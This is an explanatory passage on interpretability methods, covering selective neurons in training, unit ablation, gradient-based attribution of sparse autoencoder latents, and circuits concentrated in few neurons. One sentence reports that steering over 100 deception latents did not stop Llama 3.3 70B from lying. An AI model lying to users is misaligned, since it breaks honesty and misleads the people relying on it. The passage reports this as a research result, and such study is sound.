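Networks may develop selective units because these help early in training, even if the network can later do without them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) followed a network through 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch and fell over the next few. Penalizing selectivity in these layers from the start impaired learning, but a penalty that began after the first epoch reduced performance only slightly. The pattern resembles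 the cortical maps that grew while rats learned and then shrank, though selectivity and map area are different measures.

Removing selective units from these layers also did more harm in the early epochs than later, but even then it did less harm than removing units at random. In the final group of layers, however, selectivity stayed high, and removing the most selective units did more harm than removing random ones throughout training. So the importance of selective units depends on both the layer and the stage of training. All of these experiments used image classifiers and measured selectivity for whole classes, so the results may not apply to narrower features or to language models.

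### Removing one unit or many

Removing units one at a time can miss the influence of units that duplicate each other. Suppose two neurons, each with an activation of 1, feed a later unit whose output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either neuron leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Leavitt and Morcos give such redundancy as one reason earlier results conflicted. They cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues, who agreed with Morcos and colleagues when they removed single units but found signs that selective units help when they removed groups.

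The opposite error occurs if the later unit needs both neurons. Removing either one then destroys the whole output, so adding the two effects gives twice the actual total.

Removing a group of units accounts for duplicates, but it can also cause damage that has little to do with the concept. Many units serve several concepts. For example, removing Spanish neurons from the middle of Vicuna harmed its English as much as its Spanish. Removal also gives later layers combinations of activations that did not occur in training. The amount of damage depends on what replaces the missing activity. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues did more harm by setting units to their average activation than by setting them to zero. A likely reason is that zero is a common value for many units, whereas hundreds of units are almost never at their averages at the same time. But zero can be just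 as unusual for units that are normally active.

Researchers can estimate this collateral damage by removing the same units on inputs that don't contain the concept, and by removing random units that are equally active. If removing 200 French units raises the loss by 0.5 on French text and by 0.4 on English text, only 0.1 of the increase is specific to French. The remaining 0.4 could be collateral damage or come from removing units that the model uses for both languages.

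### Activation times effect

A more direct measure of salience multiplies each unit's activation by its effect on the output and adds up the results:

$$S = \sum_i a_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $F$ is an output of interest, such as the score a model gives to a particular answer. The derivative is the change in $F$ from a small increase in the unit's activation, divided by that increase. This method is called *attribution*. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training, gives the derivatives for every unit. Averaging $S$ over inputs that contain a concept estimates the concept's salience for that output.

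As an invented example, consider a model that judges whether a hotel review is negative. The review is sarcastic and also complains about the weather. One latent responds to sarcasm and twenty respond to different kinds of weather:

| Concept | Latents | Activation of each | Effect per unit of activation | Total attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Weather | 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |

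Weather has twenty times as many latents as sarcasm but a quarter of the influence. If ten of the weather latents pushed the score up and ten pushed it down by equal amounts, their total effect would be zero, although each would still have some effect. Influence also depends on which output is measured. If the model were asked whether to pack an umbrella, the weather latents might have much more influence than the sarcasm latent.

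Attribution assumes that a unit's effect is proportional to its activation, which isn't always true. In the earlier example of two duplicate neurons, the output is already at its maximum, so a small increase in either neuron changes nothing and both get an attribution of zero. One remedy is to raise both neurons together from zero and average the derivatives along the way. The output rises until each neuron reaches 0.5 and then stays level, so each neuron's attribution is half of the output. Raising one neuron while the other stays at 1 would still give the first an attribution of zero.

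Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well attribution predicts the effect of interventions. They used sparse autoencoders for four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming the language of a country. When removing a single latent changed the score for the right answer, attribution correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions based on how the latents' activity varied with the score were right in only 17% to 35%, partly because they used only the last position in the text. If a latent was inactive there, the prediction was no change, which counted as wrong.

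In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 when completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. A statistical method had ranked the latents by how their activity was related to the answer. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, even though this altered the activations four times as much as removing the 23rd-ranked one. Removing the 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, so that latent had been making the correct answer less likely. Guo and colleagues chose this case to illustrate the contrast, but a broader set of 28 comparisons gave a similar result. They raised and lowered each latent by up to its highest observed activation, and attribution identified the latent with the largest effect 16 times, compared with three times for the statistical method.

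For most latents set to five times their highest observed activation, attribution misestimated the effect by more than half its actual size. Some of the striking demonstrations with Claude 3 Sonnet used changes that large. Researchers have to test such changes directly to learn their effects.

### How few units carry an effect

Studies that rank units by attribution can also show how concentrated an effect is. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They measured the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verb forms. When they kept about 200 neurons at their normal activity and set all the others to their averages, the difference remained almost unchanged. When they set only those 200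 to their averages, it nearly disappeared. The attention layers ran normally in both tests. The model has about 459,000 neurons, so fewer than one in 2,000 carried nearly all of the neurons' contribution.

Even a count of influential units depends partly on the method used. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units when they used each layer's outputs instead of its neurons' activations. A less accurate method of attributing effects also required more neurons.

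In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups. They then *steered* each group, raising or lowering its activity to see how the answer changed. The group for the concept of a state had six neurons, and steering it did not change the model's top answer. The groups for Dallas and Texas had only two neurons each, and steering either one changed it. This is a single question, and a change in the top answer is a crude measure of influence, but the number of neurons in a group was a poor guide to its influence here.

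A single neuron had a large effect across all 50 questions about state capitals. In most cases, setting its activity somewhere between zero and twice its normal level could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

There is less direct evidence on whether a few latents account for most of an effect. Guo and colleagues showed that attribution finds more influential latents, but they didn't measure the top latents' share of the total effect. They cite 2025 work, including a study by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, which found that the latents most closely related to a concept in the input often aren't the ones that most affect the output. This fits the finding that intervening on more than 100 deception latents didn't stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying.

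An effect can also become concentrated in fewer units during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examined 1,024 neurons involved in a grammatical task and measured how much they added to the contribution of the network's attention heads. The 16 highest-ranked neurons accounted for a small share of that gain early in training and a large share later. The full set had 1,024 neurons both times, so its size did not reflect the change.
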